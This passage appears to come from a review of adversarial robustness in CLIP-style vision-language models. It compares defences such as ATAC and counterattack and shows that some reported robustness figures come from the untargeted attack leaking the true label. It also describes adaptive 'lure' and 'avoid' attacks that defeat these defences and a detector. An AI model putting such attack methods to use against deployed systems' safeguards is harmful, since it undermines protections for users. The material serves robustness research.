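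Tong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, report that Gaussian noise alone greatly improves CLIP's accuracy on attacked images. They also use the noisy images as reference points for moving attacked embeddings towards cleaner ones, and report that this raises robust accuracy by an average of 9.77% over 16 datasets, apparently relative to earlier methods. This seems to conflict with the finding that random noise of up to 4/255 barely helps against attacks of 1/255. Noise strength may explain the difference, since attacked embeddings become unstable only when the noise is strong enough.

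ATAC, by Su and Balogh, corrects the embedding instead of the image. It makes five altered copies $z_i$ of an incoming image $z$, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. These alterations disturb a perturbation more than they disturb the subject of the picture. The average shift is

$$\bar d=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(\phi(z_i)-\phi(z)\big)$$

If the five shifts point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine to $\bar d$ above 0.85, ATAC treats the image as attacked and replaces its embedding with $\phi(z)+7\bar d$. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, but that would move the embedding further from the altered copies, so it is almost certainly a slip.)

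The next table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Su and Balogh report for ViT-B/32 on 13 datasets. The attacker uses ten-step PGD and does not account for the defence. R-TPT is the prompt-tuning defence by Sheng and colleagues.

| Defence | Clean, 1/255 settings | Robust, 1/255 | Clean, 4/255 settings | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 3.2 | 62.6 | 0.1 |
| Counterattack | 61.4 | 38.0 | 58.7 | 19.7 |
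| R-TPT | 60.4 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 33.1 |
| ATAC | 61.4 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 80.9 |

### When the attack reveals the answer

ATAC's 80.9% can't be its true robust accuracy. It exceeds the clean accuracy, and ATAC's measured accuracy is higher at 4/255 than at 1/255, even though the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does. Under AutoAttack on six datasets, ATAC also scores higher at 4/255 (60.2%) than at 1/255 (59.3%), and both scores exceed its clean accuracy of 59.1%.

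Su and Balogh explain that an untargeted attack reveals the true label by moving the embedding away from it. ATAC estimates the direction of the attack and moves the embedding the opposite way by seven times the average shift. This can take the embedding well past its original position and towards the true class, even if CLIP had misclassified the clean image.

They tested the explanation by changing the attack on the same six datasets. ATAC scored 81.4% against ordinary PGD at 4/255. When PGD stopped as soon as the label changed, the score fell to 54.1%. It was 37.5% against a label-free attack and 35.4% against a targeted one, neither of which steers directly away from the true label.

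With a budget of 127.5/255, ATAC's score rose to 88.7%. At that budget, an attacker could turn every photograph into the same grey square, and no classifier could then do better than chance. The high score therefore measures how much information about the true label PGD leaves in the image.

### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive attack includes the defence in its calculations. Su and Balogh tried two such attacks against both ATAC and the counterattack. The "lure" attack is designed to trigger the correction and make the corrected result wrong. The "avoid" attack is designed to fool the original classifier without starting the correction. Both attacks replace the defence's on-off threshold with a smooth switch so that the attacker can compute gradients through it.

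The table gives average accuracy in per cent at 4/255, calculated from the paper's results for six datasets. The averages printed in the paper differ from these by up to three points.

| Defence | Attacker ignores defence | Avoid | Lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterattack | 16.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| ATAC | 79.7 | 24.6 | 7.7 |

Neither defence keeps much of its robustness. The counterattack result comes from an independent evaluation, but its settings differ from those of the ordinary test, with a listed counterattack budget of 2/255 instead of 4/255. One form of PGD also nearly defeated the counterattack in tests by Nie and colleagues. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* acknowledges that adaptive attacks have broken similar defences for conventional classifiers, and describes an adaptive attack on its own method but reports no results for it.

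ATAC's adaptive results come from its own developers, and 7.7% is best read as an upper bound. The attacks took only ten steps, and the percentages suggest about 240 images per dataset. An attacker could also try both strategies on each image and keep whichever worked. The attack's running time of 0.65 seconds per image would hardly deter anyone, although Su and Balogh count the longer running time as an advantage of ATAC.

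The fine-tuning tests compute gradients on the fine-tuned encoder itself, so they measure robustness against an informed attacker. AdvFLYP's 37.7% is therefore better evidence of robustness than ATAC's 60.0% at the same budget. Fine-tuning also protects against attackers who use the wrong model. Schlarmann and colleagues made adversarial images at 4/255 on LLaVA with the original encoder, which reduced its captioning score to 3.1. On the same images, LLaVA with a FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scored 105.3.

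A system could also try to detect attacked images and refuse to classify them. A4D, the 2026 detector by Krakover and colleagues, looks for the consistent shift that attacks cause in CLIP's embedding, but it is much weaker against attacks that make the smallest change needed. An attacker who knew about the detector could also try to suppress the shift, much as the avoid attack tries to lower ATAC's consistency score. That score separates clean images from ordinary PGD images almost perfectly, yet the avoid attack still makes ATAC misclassify about three quarters of images.
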